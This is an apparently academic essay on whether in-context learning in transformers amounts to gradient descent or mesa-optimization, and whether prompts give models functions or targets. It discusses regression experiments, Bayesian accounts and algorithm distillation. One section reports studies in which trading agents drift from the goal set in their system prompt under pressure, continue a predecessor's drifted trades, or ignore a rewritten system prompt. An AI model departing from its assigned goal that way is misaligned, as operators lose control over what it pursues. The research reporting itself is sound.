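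The layer also updates the examples, which makes a second step possible. It subtracts what w = 1 would predict from each output, turning (1, 2) into (1, 1) and (2, 4) into (2, 2). A second layer with the same weights then adds 0.1 × (−1 × 3 − 2 × 6) = −1.5 to the query token, which brings the prediction to 4.5. In the ordinary calculation, w goes to 1 and then 1.5, but the transformer never stores w. The examples' shrinking outputs show how much remains to be fitted.

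### What training finds

This shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear attention layer on regression tasks. In most experiments, each task had its own random linear rule, ten examples with ten-dimensional inputs, and one query. The layer never saw the same task twice. As a control, they used the constructed layer with the step size that worked best over 10,000 tasks.

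On 10,000 further tasks, the trained and constructed layers made almost the same predictions and responded almost identically to small changes in the query. The researchers also compared the weights, because this kind of agreement can't show that two systems use the same algorithm. After they corrected for a difference in scale, the two sets of weights matched, and a layer that used their average performed just as well. Both layers got worse by the same amount on inputs larger than any in training. When either layer was applied repeatedly with the same damping, the loss fell at the same rate, although training had used only one application.

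For a single linear layer this is strong evidence, since the layer has hardly any other parts that could carry out a different method. The result is also less surprising than it sounds, because one step of gradient descent from w = 0 predicts (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢx, a sum of products that linear attention is well suited to compute. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for random linear regression data, implementing one gradient step gives the lowest training loss such a limited layer can reach, which explains why the trained layer does it.

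Networks with several layers are harder to describe. They outperform the same number of steps of plain gradient descent, apparently because they correct for curvature, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes. In the worked example, the curvature is the mean of the squared inputs, (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. Dividing the slope of −5 by 2.5 gives −2, and subtracting this from w moves it from 0 to the right answer, 2, in one step. Algorithms that use curvature like this are called second-order methods. With many input variables, the curvature differs between directions, so no single step size suits them all.

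Von Oswald and colleagues found that GD++, their variant of gradient descent, describes the deeper networks well. Before each step, GD++ multiplies the inputs by I − γXXᵀ, where X is the matrix of inputs and γ is adjustable. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions of high curvature. A network that applied one layer twice matched GD++ almost perfectly. A network with five different layers did too, but only after the researchers tuned a separate step size and γ for each layer, ten numbers in all. Averaging the two sets of weights no longer worked reliably. The five-layer match is weaker evidence than the single-layer result, because the researchers adjusted the algorithm until it fitted. The match was worse with ordinary softmax attention.

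The first experiments also trained networks specifically to solve regression problems from examples, whereas developers train language models to predict the next token. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, moved closer to that setting. They trained transformers to predict the next item in a sequence from a simulated system. In the simplest system, each state is a fixed matrix times the previous state, plus some noise. Other systems hid part of the state or changed it in a nonlinear way. Every sequence used a new random matrix, so a network could not do well by memorising one. It had to estimate the matrix from the sequence so far, which is again a regression, with each state as an input and the next state as its output. If Φ is the estimated matrix and s₁, s₂, … are the states, the loss at time t is

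Lₜ(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sₖ₊₁ − Φsₖ‖²,

where the sum covers the pairs of neighbouring states seen so far.

The researchers first tested whether the networks put these pairs together, using probes, which are linear decoders trained to read a quantity off a network's activations. After training, a probe could recover the previous state almost perfectly from the first layer's activations for the current state, so early layers had joined neighbouring states into examples. When the researchers gave ready-made pairs to a network with one linear attention layer, it learned an almost exact step of gradient descent.

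For deeper networks, the researchers proposed an algorithm in which most layers build up an approximate correction for curvature, after which one gradient step comes close to the best fit. Probes for the next state and for the corrected input both worked better in later layers and with longer contexts. In standard transformers with three and seven attention layers, the error also fell with context length almost exactly as it does for three and seven steps of the algorithm. The researchers had tuned the algorithm to perform well, not to imitate the networks, so this match is more impressive than the one for GD++.

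Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that later layers use it. Von Oswald and colleagues also designed a new attention layer that finds the best fit in one step, and a two-layer network containing it performed best of all the models they tested. But any good regression solver should do well on tasks that call for regression, so this result is little evidence of how standard transformers solve them. In a more direct test, the researchers replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to copy its outputs. When the inputs had enough dimensions, this made little difference from the second layer onwards. So the linear theory may describe most layers of these standard transformers, even though they use softmax.

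The results also bear on a rival account, in which deep transformers approximate second-order methods instead of taking repeated gradient steps. The proposed algorithm inverts a curvature matrix, which is the main operation in a second-order method, and then takes one gradient step. On these tasks, the two accounts differ more in terminology than in what they claim the layers compute. A more distant rival is the induction head, a circuit that finds earlier items similar to the current one and predicts whatever followed them, without fitting anything. Von Oswald and colleagues found that prediction by similarity got worse as the inputs gained dimensions, while regression was hardly affected, so retrieval is a poor explanation of what their networks did. It could still be a good explanation for other tasks.

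*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) analyses a one-layer linear transformer trained to predict the next item of a sequence. It gives a condition on the data that is sufficient for the transformer to learn a step of gradient descent. When the condition fails, the trained transformer does not in general perform plain gradient descent.

### Whether these networks are mesa-optimizers

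Both studies by von Oswald's group call the trained networks mesa-optimizers, a term from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019). *Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for ones that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. Mesa-optimization occurs when one optimizer, such as a training algorithm, produces a model that is itself an optimizer. The objective of the original optimizer is the base objective, and the objective of the model it produces is the mesa-objective. For the regression networks, the base objective is the error on the final query or the next item, averaged over many contexts, and the proposed mesa-objective is the squared error on the examples in one context.

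The constructed layer probably does not meet this definition. It does not compute L(w) or compare the scores of different values of w. Its weights implement one formula, which happens to give the gradient of the squared error. Making the layer minimize the absolute error instead would require different machinery, because it has no stored objective to change. If the definition did not require an explicit objective, almost any program would count as an optimizer of something, and the triviality objection would apply again.

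One reply is that the examples determine where the squared error is lowest, so a new context moves the layer towards a new solution. With (1, 3) and (2, 6) in the context, the same weights would move w towards 3. In this sense the context supplies part of the objective. But outer training built the use of squared error and the treatment of these tokens as data to fit into the weights, which is why the network fits a line at all. For the question of targets, this division between context and weights matters more than whether the word "optimizer" applies.

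### From small networks to language models

Language models differ from these networks in size, tasks and training. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that this equivalence holds for any well-defined task and any weights that ordinary pretraining produces. The construction establishes a version of the first claim but provides little evidence for the second.

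Shen and colleagues also compared the construction with real language models. In LLaMa-7B, which represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, the construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, but they found far fewer entries even close to zero. The construction also divides by the number of examples, and they ask how a model would get that number. They then followed GPT-J through part of its training. Its ability to classify news stories from examples stayed about the same while its weights kept changing, which suggests that the ability doesn't depend on one particular set of weights.

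These objections are stronger against the literal construction than against the general idea. Only the product of the key and query matrices has to match the construction, as von Oswald and colleagues note. The matrices themselves can therefore be much denser than those in the construction, and a model's weights could change a good deal while it kept computing the same step.

Shen and colleagues also compared how sensitive in-context learning and gradient descent are to the order of examples. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples averages over them, so their order makes no difference. The researchers gave LLaMa-7B eight classified news stories in ten different orders, found that the two methods differed in their sensitivity to order, and concluded that they are probably not equivalent. This rules out an exact match with order-independent gradient descent, but an approximate match is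 still possible, because order matters in any transformer where each example's activations can draw on earlier examples but not later ones. In other comparisons on the same model, the two methods changed the output probabilities in different ways, and how they compared varied with the dataset and the number of examples. Shen and colleagues describe the equivalence as an open hypothesis, which seems right.

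A result from 2025 seems at first to settle the matter. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention layer followed by an ordinary layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention layer's output for the query alone and a′ its output when the context is present. They prove that the context has the same effect on the network's output as changing W by

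ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

and removing the context. With single numbers, suppose W = 4, a = 2 and a′ = 3. With the context, the next layer computes 4 × 3 = 12. The formula gives ΔW = 4 × 1 × 2/4 = 2, and without the context the changed weight gives (4 + 2) × 2 = 12. The result does not require linear attention or a regression task. It also holds token by token: as each token joins the context, the equivalent change in W grows by a further step, and Dherin and colleagues show that one can write these steps as gradient descent on a loss that changes with every token.

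However, the network never performs this calculation. Dherin and colleagues state that the weight change is implicit, meaning that the network's output is the same as if its weights had changed. The change also depends on the query, so a context does not in general turn one fixed network into another. They also grant that the gradient form follows from simple algebra. For any sequence of changes Gᵢ to a matrix W, one can define the loss Lᵢ(W) = −trace(GᵢᵀW)/h, and a step of size h down its gradient is exactly Gᵢ. The equivalence holds even for an untrained network with random weights.

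The triviality objection from the philosophy of function applies here. For any sequence of updates, a mathematician can find a loss that it descends, just as an observer can find a reward that any given recorded behaviour maximizes. Finding such a loss does not show that the network aims to lower it. For linear attention with suitably chosen weights, however, Dherin and colleagues recover an exact step of gradient descent on the squared error of the examples, in line with the 2022 construction. They also report that in experiments with linear functions, the implicit changes closely followed those of fine-tuning (further training of the weights).

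Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the theorem to every position in the sequence, to later blocks of layers, and to blocks with normalisation. They checked it on simple regression tasks and left large models to future work. The newer theory covers more realistic transformers than the 2022 construction does but proves less about them. It shows that the effect of a context can be written as a change of weights, not that language models lower any particular error as they process the context.

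### Whether gradient descent selects anything

Suppose, in favour of the own-history reading, that a network does take gradient steps on the examples in its context. It is still unclear whether anything has been selected. A program could fit the same two examples by trial and error, making random changes to w and keeping only those that reduce the loss. It might try 0.3, replace it with 1, reject −2 and eventually settle near 2. Gradient descent also approaches 2, but it calculates each change from the errors. It goes from 0 to 1 to 1.5 without trying and rejecting any alternative to 1.

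This is a problem on Garson's theory, as it was for outer training, because w has no rivals to outlast. The examples in the context are not rivals either, because none of them displaces another. Arthur's conditions don't require a population, but they do require random variation. Gradient steps on a fixed set of examples have none, because the same context always leads to the same steps. Arthur tolerates biased search, but even that produces variants that can succeed or fail.

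The gradient gives the change in loss for every small change in w, so a defender of selection could answer that it does compare variants. But these comparisons are hypothetical, and selected effects depend on what earlier variants actually did. The values of w that gradient descent skips never existed, so they did nothing.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein reply to the worry that gradient descent, unlike mutation, is directed. They argue that this difference doesn't matter for theories that derive content from function, because in both cases an optimization process creates a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

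They seem right that randomness is not what matters. If zebras' genes had been biased towards producing stripes, the stripes could still have spread because they kept flies off, and keeping flies off would still be their function. But the striped zebras in this example still outlast plain ones. The reply therefore shows that selection can work on directed variation, but not that directed change is enough when there is nothing to select from. It is more persuasive as a proposal to replace selection with optimization as the source of functions.

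Goldstein and Levinstein are discussing outer training, where this proposal has a clear advantage because developers write the loss into the training program. What the process optimizes therefore does not depend on how an observer describes it. Nobody writes down a loss for the inner process, so researchers have to infer one from weights and activations, and Dherin and colleagues show algebraically that some loss will always fit. The evidence singles out squared error quite well for the single linear layer, but it doesn't single out a loss for a large language model, so the reply has no definite loss to apply to there.

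Whether the outer process works by selection doesn't determine whether the inner one does. Evolution by random mutation could produce a network that takes gradient steps in its context, and training by gradient descent could produce a network that tries out actions and keeps those that bring reward.

Accounts based on learning from feedback are more promising for the inner process. Shea's account doesn't require rivals or copies, and supervised training plausibly counts as learning from feedback. If repeated error correction gave AlexNet the function of classifying images, it's not obvious why repeated correction within a context couldn't give a network the function of fitting the examples in that context.

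AlexNet produced an answer to each training picture before the algorithm corrected it, whereas the attention layer produces no answers to its examples. When w₀ is 0, the "error" that the layer uses for each example is the known output with a minus sign. We could equally say that the layer adds up the known outputs, weighted by how well their inputs match the query, and that description involves no feedback. There is a better case for feedback in a second layer, because it works on what the first layer left unexplained (the 1 and 2 that remain of the original 2 and 4), so what it does depends on how well the first layer did. A feedback account therefore makes deep networks better candidates than shallow ones for having functions of their own.

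Even there, the feedback is limited, because the outputs in the context would be 2 and 4 whatever the network predicted. The rat, by contrast, got saccharin only because it pressed. By Butlin's distinction, a network that learned only this way could gain a function but not a goal, since its predictions don't affect its later inputs.

The mechanism reading explains the same facts with fewer assumptions. Outer training favoured networks that fit whatever examples they receive, so when the context contains (1, 2) and (2, 4), the network's activations have the derived function of fitting those two pairs. Outer training also sets the step size to suit its own tasks. Suppose we multiply these numbers by 10, giving (10, 20) and (20, 40), and keep the step size at 0.2. The slope is now −500, so the first step takes w from 0 to 100 when the right answer is 2. This failure to fit the examples does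 not show that a standard came from the context, because a mechanism that works only under the conditions for which selection shaped it would fail in the same way.

The networks that von Oswald and colleagues trained on simulated systems are a clearer case. After training, the researchers gave them regression problems in which inputs and outputs alternated (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on). The networks could use the examples, but they did worse than they should have, and their error rose before it fell. The researchers traced this to the way the networks had learned to pair each item with the next. This suits a continuous sequence, but here it also pairs y₁ with x₂, which are unrelated. With n examples, the network fits n − 1 false pairs along with the true ones.

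The fitting process cannot drop the false pairs, because it only adjusts the regression to whatever pairs the early layers produce. If the context were selecting among ways of pairing, we might expect the false pairs to be eliminated as evidence against them accumulated. Inserting a separator token after each example and training that token on regression problems produced a large improvement, but that correction came from more outer training.

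## Language models given a few worked examples

Outer training required the regression networks to do little except fit regressions. Developers train large language models to predict text, but after a few examples in a prompt these models can also translate, sort reviews or name opposites. The task in the prompt seems to go beyond the outer training task, so it is a more promising source of a separate target. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the example of a prompt about colours to argue that such prompts can even give a model functions that concern the world outside text.

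### Colour words and their codes

An RGB code describes a colour by the amounts of red, green and blue light in it, each from 0 to 255. Red is (255, 0, 0), and cyan, a mixture of green and blue, is (0, 255, 255). In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave several language models prompts that paired colour words with codes, then tested them on colours not in the examples. The smaller models did poorly, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, handled some of the new colours.

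GPT-3 might have memorized the answers, since the web has many tables of colour codes. So Patel and Pavlick also rotated the space of colours, which changes the words' codes but preserves the distances between colours. A rotation might, for example, move red to (0, 255, 0), green to (0, 0, 255) and cyan to (255, 0, 255). A model that represents how colours relate to one another could infer the other colours' codes from a few such pairs. GPT-3 still generalized after a rotation, and did much worse when the researchers assigned the codes at random.

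Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's internal states can be about things outside text. They require that a state carry information about the thing, and that a history of learning or selection have given the state the function of carrying it. They think human writing supplies the information. Most people have only heard or read about enriched uranium, but can still think about it. The function is harder to supply, because whether a model predicts the next token correctly depends only on the text. They therefore distinguish the "proximate" function of predicting the next token from "ultimate" functions, which a model fulfils by predicting tokens.

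Their main source of ultimate functions is fine-tuning on human ratings that reward truthful answers. For models without it, the 2023 preprint offers in-context learning as another source, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The examples set a task that goes beyond predicting the next word, such as mapping colour words to codes.

2. Whether an answer succeeds at this task depends on how the world is.

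3. In-context learning is a genuine form of learning although the weights stay fixed, because researchers have shown that it is equivalent to a kind of gradient descent.

4. Learning can give a system a function.

5. So the model acquires a function that concerns the world, and it misrepresents when its internal states are inadequate to the task.

They accept that nothing learned this way outlasts the context. They also make a more speculative claim about prompts without examples, in domains such as board games where the rules determine what is correct.

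The April 2023 preprint of *The Vector Grounding Problem* calls in-context learning genuine but transient learning. A revision describes it as a form of meta-learning, in which outer training teaches a network how to learn, and claims that it can "dynamically select activation patterns". Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, responds to a 2025 version and describes its argument as one about mesa-optimization. A journal published the final paper in February 2026. In a 2026 blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue from fine-tuning and, more tentatively, from training on text prediction, but they do not mention in-context learning. It is safer to treat the in-context argument as a proposal in the preprints than as a central part of their current view.

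The third step is weak because the equivalence with gradient descent is still an open hypothesis for language models. The appeal to meta-learning avoids this problem, but it is also compatible with the mechanism reading. If outer training taught the network how to learn from examples, whatever it learns from them could have a derived function. The word "select" doesn't support the own-history reading either, since a telephone exchange selects a line when someone dials a number, even though no line has lasted longer than the others because of what it did.

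The rotated colours raise a difficulty for the second step. When a prompt contains rotated codes, cyan's real code, (0, 255, 255), is the wrong answer. So the prompt seems to set its own standard, but that standard is agreement with the prompt's pairs. The rotated task could be taken to concern the world, since a model needs to know how real colours resemble each other to do it, but the model learned those resemblances in outer training. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* adds that a defender of this approach needs functions directed at particular things in the world. A function of continuing a table correctly does not yet meet that requirement, because it is not directed at cyan.

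### Recognising a task or learning one

Xie and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the main rival account, on which the examples only help the model to identify a task it already knows. A document usually keeps to one topic and style, so a model predicts it better after working out what kind of document it is. Xie and colleagues call the kind of document a concept and treat a prompt as evidence about it. The model's prediction is then an average over concepts:

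P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

As the examples accumulate, one concept gets nearly all the probability, and the model predicts almost as if it had been given the concept from the start. Xie and colleagues proved that this can happen even though a prompt of unrelated examples looks unlike any training document. Their proof applies to artificial text from a mixture of hidden Markov models, simple systems that produce words as they move between unseen states.

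If examples only identify a task, wrong answers in them should do little harm. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) replaced the correct labels in classification prompts with random ones and found that performance barely fell. The examples seemed to help mostly by showing the format, the possible labels and the kind of text to expect. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) reversed the labels, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and vice versa. Small models' answers changed little, but large models could follow the reversed labels.

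Both results can fit the Bayesian account. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that a prompt uses labels in the ordinary way and 0.1 to the hypothesis that it reverses them. Suppose also that under either hypothesis one label in five is a slip. A glowing review with the label "negative" then has a probability of 0.2 if the labels are ordinary and 0.8 if they are reversed. After one such example, the probability of reversal is

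(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.08/0.26 ≈ 0.31.

A second example raises it to 0.64 and a third to 0.88. With random labels, about half the examples support ordinary use and half support reversed use. Each ordinary label multiplies the odds in favour of ordinary use by four and each reversed label divides them by four, so on average the effects cancel out and the odds stay where they started. This explanation assumes that the model gives little weight to the hypothesis that the labels are random. Over 16 evenly split examples, the odds of that hypothesis against each of the others would rise by a factor of about 36.

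*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a few attention heads inside language models carry a compact code for the task shown in the examples. The researchers extracted this code, a list of numbers, from prompts with pairs of opposites. When they inserted it into the activations for an unrelated text, the model produced the opposite of a new word there. The same method worked for translation from English to Spanish. This fits the idea that examples identify a task the rest of the network can already do. By Dretske's distinction, the examples look like a structuring cause, since they make a later word trigger its opposite. But a structuring cause can operate without any learning, as when an electrician wires a doorbell.

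Other results are harder to describe as recognition. Researchers placed familiar words such as "bird", "milk" and "opera" at random on a grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B a long sequence of words produced by moving between neighbours on the grid. As the context grew, the arrangement of the model's activations for these words came to match the grid. This arrangement could not have been in the training data. The data may have included many other sequences with a spatial structure, though, so a defender of the recognition explanation could say that the model identified the general task and then filled in the details.

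Experiments with small networks suggest that the disagreement is partly about how broad a "task" is. Raventós and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied how many linear rules a transformer was trained on. With few rules, it behaved as if every new problem had to follow one of them. With enough rules, it could also solve problems that followed new ones. Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe both behaviours as Bayesian, with the candidate rules limited to those seen in training in the first case and covering the whole range they were drawn from in the second. If the candidates include every possible linear rule, identifying the right one is what we would normally call learning it.

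Showing that a model can do something new in context therefore doesn't decide between the own-history reading and the mechanism reading. A new regression rule can come from a procedure that involves no selection, and a process that does select could pick a task the model already knew. The post *In context learning* questions the boundary between training and context, and suggests treating training and inference as one function that takes a prior, some data and an input and gives an output. A model trained only on texts that begin with "Once upon a time" is then much like a model trained on the whole internet and prompted with the same words. This is a good reason not to dismiss the context just because it comes after training. But training data and context can affect a prediction in similar ways without both doing so through selection.

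### Bayesian updating and the replicator equation

In evolutionary theory, the replicator equation describes how the shares of different types in a population change. If type i has the share xᵢ and each of its members leaves fᵢ offspring on average, its share in the next generation is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ fᵢ / Σ xⱼ fⱼ.

Bayes' rule for a hypothesis hᵢ after an example e is

P(hᵢ | e) = P(hᵢ) P(e | hᵢ) / Σ P(hⱼ) P(e | hⱼ).

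The two formulas have the same form, with probabilities in place of shares and likelihoods in place of numbers of offspring. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (Harper, 2009) and an appendix to *Dynamics of Bayesian updating with dependent data and misspecified models* (Shalizi, 2009) discuss the connection. Suppose 10% of a herd of zebras are striped, and plain zebras leave 0.2 surviving foals each on average, while striped ones leave 0.8. The herd shrinks, but the striped share rises to 31%, 64% and 88% over three generations, exactly as the probability of reversed labels does.

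This seems to help the own-history reading. The candidate tasks would be the variants, one would outlast the others by fitting the examples, and the prompt would have selected it. But many other processes have this form. Suppose 90% of the atoms in a flask are of an isotope that loses four fifths of its atoms each hour, and 10% are of an isotope that loses one fifth. The longer-lived isotope's share also rises to 31%, 64% and 88% over the first three hours. Nobody thinks its atoms have the function of lasting, or that an atom malfunctions when it decays early.

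The comparison with evolution therefore brings back the triviality objection. The equation applies wherever shares grow or shrink by different factors, whether or not anything was selected. The hypotheses' probabilities must add up to 1, so one can rise only if another falls, but this doesn't show competition, because the same is true of the isotopes' shares, and their atoms have no effect on each other. To meet Garson's condition about shared resources, the candidate tasks would have to correspond to parts of the network that affect one another through some limited resource. Softmax attention could be that resource, because each head divides a fixed total of attention among the positions in the context. But finding a code for the task the model ends up doing is not evidence that codes for other tasks lost a competition for attention.

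Another problem is that hypotheses don't gain probability through their effects, as stripes spread through their effect on flies. A hypothesis that gives the next example a probability of 0.8 does nothing to bring that example about, because somebody wrote the example before the model processed any of the prompt. Bayesian updating also produces no new variants, since a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero. In Arthur's terms, updating resembles weathering more than cumulative selection. Outer training supplied both the hypotheses and their starting probabilities.

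The Bayesian account makes predictions that can fail, so it isn't trivial. For instance, if the examples are independent given the task, their order should make no difference, since the likelihoods multiply to the same product in any order. In real language models, the order often does make a difference. Falck and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related requirement, that a model's current prediction should equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing more data. They found violations and concluded that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. It may still be approximately Bayesian in some settings. The claim that a network has Dherin and colleagues' implicit loss can't fail a test like this, because every network has one.

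### Standards borrowed from people

Even if examples give a model a function, that function might concern only text, or the beliefs of the people who wrote it. The ICML 2026 paper *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* raises this problem for teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain what a state represents by its function. It argues that current language models have trouble meeting these theories' requirement of a selection history. It also argues that, after pre-training, the models' activations represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards human beliefs. Its abstract draws no conclusions about in-context learning.

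*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* takes a more generous view of fine-tuning, arguing that human ratings select against inappropriate answers because they are inappropriate, so producing appropriate and even true answers can become part of a model's task. The two papers disagree about what the ratings select for. "True" and "believed by raters" fit the rewards equally well when raters believe something true, but when raters are wrong, the rewards follow their beliefs, just as a rat's rewards follow sweetness when a food is sweet but contains no sugar. This is the problem of grain, and here it favours the ICML paper.

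The argument also applies to worked examples. If the writer of a colour prompt is mistaken about the code for teal, the examples push the model towards that mistake, and nothing else in the prompt corrects it. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes the related point that in-context learning comes with no principled guarantee that the model keeps a representational relation with the world, because people can freely alter what goes into a context.

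That seems too strong as an objection to functions in general. An experimenter can change what a lever delivers as freely as a user can change a prompt, and the rat's pressing still has a function. But the objection does show that, unless something else connects the standard in a prompt to the world, it is connected only to the extent that the prompt's author makes it so.

Cojocariu discusses in-context learning only briefly. He grants that training involves genuine selection, but asks what it selects for. A frog whose eye responds to shadows instead of flies goes hungry, so the world that its states represent also selects them. Raters, by contrast, compare a model's text with their own beliefs, and the model receives only a numerical reward, so its selection history is connected to the world through the raters. Cojocariu thinks the same criticism applies more strongly to in-context learning,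 which he considers even more clearly confined to language.

One of Cojocariu's own examples makes this last step doubtful. He imagines settlers on Mars with a model trained on Earth. For them "outside" soon means a lethal vacuum, but the model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air. He holds that its associations would begin to shift only when text by the settlers entered a future training corpus. But if the settlers described the conditions in the prompt, the model might give better advice at once. It would still be relying on their contact with the planet. If an instrument outside the base instead wrote its pressure readings straight into the context, the model would receive information about the planet without relying on human judgement. For this kind of input, in-context adaptation depends less on raters than fine-tuning does.

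Cojocariu could reply that the instrument provides information but doesn't select anything, since none of its answers persists because it kept anyone alive. This is right for a fixed list of instrument readings or examples. But it is a different objection from the one about borrowed standards, and a better one against the own-history reading. The source of a standard affects what the target is about. If someone trains a dog to sit by rewarding it, sitting has a function for the dog, even though the standard was the trainer's. A model could likewise have a target that concerns only text and that it owes entirely to other people, and the objections about grounding don't rule this out.

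### How long a target set by context lasts

A target that comes from the context can last no longer than the context does, but an agent's context can be very long. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models keep to an assigned goal over such contexts. Each model managed a portfolio in a simulated stock market. The researchers used the system prompt, the instructions at the start of the context, to assign it the goal of either maximizing profit or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The two goals required different stocks, so they could tell from a model's trades which goal it was following.

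In one experiment, agents traded for 30 quarters while news stories and emails favoured the other goal. Stakeholders might complain about the fund's direction, but no message told the agent to change its goal. The researchers measured the share of the budget that an agent invested in line with its assigned goal and compared it with the share in a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a drift score of 0.2. They averaged the scores over 20 runs.

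All four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) drifted. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the system prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it stated that the goal was low emissions. This difference may reflect preferences from outer training, though the models drifted in both directions. A prompt that called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. With suitable tools and prompting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Arike and colleagues also found that agents drifted more after spending longer on a temporary goal that they were supposed to drop, and that drift accompanied a growing tendency to match patterns in the context.

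*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. It used a more explicit prompt and a score that could return to zero if an agent recovered. Under the original kind of pressure, the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps, while GPT-4o mini still drifted. So the high drift scores from 2025 no longer apply to language models in general.

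The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. The system prompt still said to maximize profit, but the context contained a long record of trades against that goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. Models that reason before acting resisted it better, although some identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the assigned goal. In another test, the models took over after GPT-4o mini had spent 32 steps on a temporary goal. Most put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones, and only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a drift score of zero within ten steps. The effect may also depend on the setting, since a simulated emergency room gave only preliminary evidence that these results carry over.

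In inherited drift, the new agent had made none of the earlier trades, so their consequences for it cannot explain why it continued them. The more natural explanation is that it continued a pattern, as it does with a list of colour codes. A pattern in the context can thus change what an agent does without any selection by consequences.

A defender of the own-history reading can point out that drift is a change in behaviour, and that a target can survive a failure to meet it, as a broken arm keeps its function. But the system prompt set the agents' target before any of them had bought a share, so selection through trading results in the context could not have established it. The target more plausibly has authority because developers train models to follow system prompts, in which case keeping to it is a derived function.

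Models do not always follow the system prompt, either. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal and left the record of trades in place. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the version that reasons before acting usually adopted it. Both versions faced the same kind of conflict between an instruction and a record, so the context alone cannot explain whether the agent followed the instruction or the record.

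## Algorithm distillation: transformers trained on records of learning

The worked examples in a prompt stay the same whatever the model answers, so no answer can persist because of its consequences. Selection by consequences requires a network whose own actions affect what enters its context. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer of this kind to predict what a reinforcement learning algorithm did over the whole course of its learning. With its weights frozen, the transformer then got better at new tasks by trial and error. Outer training scored only how well it imitated the algorithm, but within a context it earns more reward over time. The own-history reading and the mechanism reading can therefore give it different targets.

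### How the method works

Algorithm distillation has four steps:

1. Researchers choose many tasks of the same kind and run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, the source, on each one separately. The source acts almost at random at first and changes its weights until it does well.

2. They save every observation, action and reward in order, including those from the early failures.

3. They train a transformer to predict the source's next action from the record so far. Each training passage covers several episodes, an episode being one attempt at the task.

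4. They freeze the transformer's weights and let it act in a new task. Its context starts empty and fills up with its own observations, actions and rewards. Once the context is full, the oldest entries drop out.

If oₜ is the observation at step t, aₜ is the action the source took, and hₜ₋₁ is the record up to that point, the loss is

L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where θ stands for the transformer's weights and the sum covers every step of every record. A prediction that gives the source's action a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one that gives it 0.1 adds 2.3. Rewards are part of the record, so the transformer can use them as evidence about what the source did next. But a high reward does nothing to lower the loss. If the source walked away from the goal at some step, the transformer does best by predicting that it walked away. The transformer also takes no actions during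 its training, so nothing it does could bring a reward.

The source acts better late in a record than early, so no fixed way of acting predicts the whole record well. To predict the source's next action, the transformer has to work out from the context how much the source had learned. Laskin and colleagues argue that the transformer must therefore learn a "policy improvement operator", a procedure that takes a record of behaviour and produces slightly better behaviour.

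### What the distilled networks can do

Laskin and colleagues chose tasks that a network cannot identify from its observations alone. Dark Room is a grid of 81 cells with an invisible goal in one cell. The network observes only its own coordinates. It starts each 20-step episode in the middle, can move in four directions or stay put, and receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends on the goal. A harder version has 289 cells and gives a reward only once per episode. In Dark Key-to-Door, the network must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, for a reward of 1 each. There are 81² = 6,561 ways to place them, and fewer than 2,000 of these occurred in training. In Watermaze, the network must find a hidden platform in a three-dimensional arena from first-person images.

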